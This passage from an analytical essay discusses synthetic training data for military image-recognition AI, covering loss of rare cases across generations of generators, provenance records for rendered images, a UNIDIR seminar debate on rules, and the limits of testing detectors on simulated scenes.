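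Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose 5 of an archive's 1,000 images show a T-72 in snow, and a generator that copies the archive's proportions perfectly makes 1,000 new images. The chance that none of them shows the tank in snow is

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent.

If developers train each later generator only on the previous one's images, the number of snow images drifts up and down, and once it reaches zero, it stays there. The chance of reaching zero is about 21 percent within five rounds and 42 percent within ten. A generator that produces typical images too often would lose the rare ones sooner.

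Researchers have since found that keeping real data in the training set limits the loss. If every round trains on the 1,000 original images as well as 1,000 generated ones, at least 5 of the 2,000 show the tank in snow, so the share of such images can never fall below half the original, however many rounds follow.

A conventional renderer does not learn from its own images, so it can keep producing new ones without this kind of drift. Armies are more exposed to it when they retrain diffusion models or collect web images without knowing which are synthetic. Real data also cannot preserve a condition that nobody has filmed, such as a decoy that exists only in simulation. Developers would have to keep the original rendered images of the decoy or render it again.

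### What a full record would contain

Defenders of synthetic data can reply that its origin is easier to document than any field recording's, because a renderer works from a finite set of instructions, while no record can list everything that happened in front of a drone's camera. Deng reports a related argument that people trust synthetic data less than real data and may therefore be more willing to set up checks on it.

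A useful record for each image would have at least six entries:

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Generator version, with a hash of its files | Finds every image made with a faulty or altered release |
| The generator's own training data | Shows whether poison or earlier synthetic images could have passed through it |
| Scene settings | Show which weather, distances and backgrounds the designer chose |
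| Random seed, the number that fixes the software's "random" choices | Lets someone make the same image again |
| Source of each 3D model | Finds every image that rests on the same guess about enemy equipment |
| Permanent "synthetic" mark | Keeps the image out of collections that should contain only real recordings |

With the seed, an inspector can render a sample of the images again and compare their hashes with those in the record, a check that no field recording allows. Different graphics hardware may round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector needs the same set-up or has to allow small differences in the pixels.

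The record also makes some mistakes easier to correct. If troops capture the launcher and find no panel on it, the designer can fix the 3D model and render every affected image again with its original settings. Correcting the same gap in field data would mean filming the launcher again. But the designer can't use the record to detect the mistake before the capture.

The "synthetic" mark belongs in the signed record, with a link to every crop or copy. Hiding the mark in the pixels could keep it from getting lost, but if most decoys in a training set are synthetic, a detector could learn to recognise the mark instead of the decoy.

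For a diffusion model, the entry on training data will often be incomplete, because an army can list the few photographs it added but not the vast number of web images the original developer used. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for rendered scenes than for pictures from a public generator.

### The debate at UNIDIR

The disagreement over rules was apparent at a UNIDIR seminar in October 2024. Mantellassi reports proposals to label synthetic data clearly, publish how it was made, and set procedures for holding its makers accountable. States should also find out who made a dataset, why, and on what assumptions, since data from abroad may not reflect the region where they will use it.

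Mantellassi also says that synthetic data can make responsibility harder to trace, because it adds another group of people, often at an outside company, between the real world and the finished model. This is compatible with the defenders' argument if the company hands over its full record. At the time, however, no international standard specified what companies should record, although two standards bodies, the IEEE and ISO, had begun work on synthetic data.

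Seminar participants did not agree on whether synthetic data needs its own rules. Mantellassi would start by applying existing ideas such as traceability and reliability, and notes the concern that rigid guidelines could be premature in such a young field. Closeness to reality, the usual measure of quality, does not always suit military work, because planners may want scenes unlike anything that has happened. It is also unresolved whether export controls should cover some synthetic datasets, which could help malicious groups build AI.

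### Testing on generated data

Both UNIDIR publications support using synthetic data for both training and testing. Deng describes a US Army experiment in which a classifier trained on ground-level pictures did worse on views from directly overhead. Synthetic images let developers vary the angle and compare several models under the same conditions. Mantellassi suggests that allies could build shared synthetic sets to train and test their systems without exchanging secret footage.

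Testing a detector on synthetic images can miss errors in its training data if the test images contain the same errors. Suppose a simulator gives every dummy launcher cold wheels. A detector trained on its images learns to identify dummies by their cold wheels, and it scores 98 percent on new images from the same simulator because they share that assumption. If the enemy heats the wheels of its dummies, the detector may report most of them as real launchers.

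A second simulator, with 3D models from another source, would catch some of these errors, but not a deception that both teams believed. Poor results on synthetic images are therefore more informative than good ones, because they reveal a weakness to investigate, while a high score is little evidence of performance on equipment that nobody has examined.

Buyers with few resources may struggle to insist on an independent test. Mantellassi notes that private companies have most of the ability to evaluate synthetic datasets, so a state may have to rely on industry for both the data and the assurance that it is sound. Such a state could ask an ally to re-render a random sample from the supplier's records. That would confirm how the supplier made the images, but the state would still need some real recordings to check whether the simulated enemy resembles the actual one.
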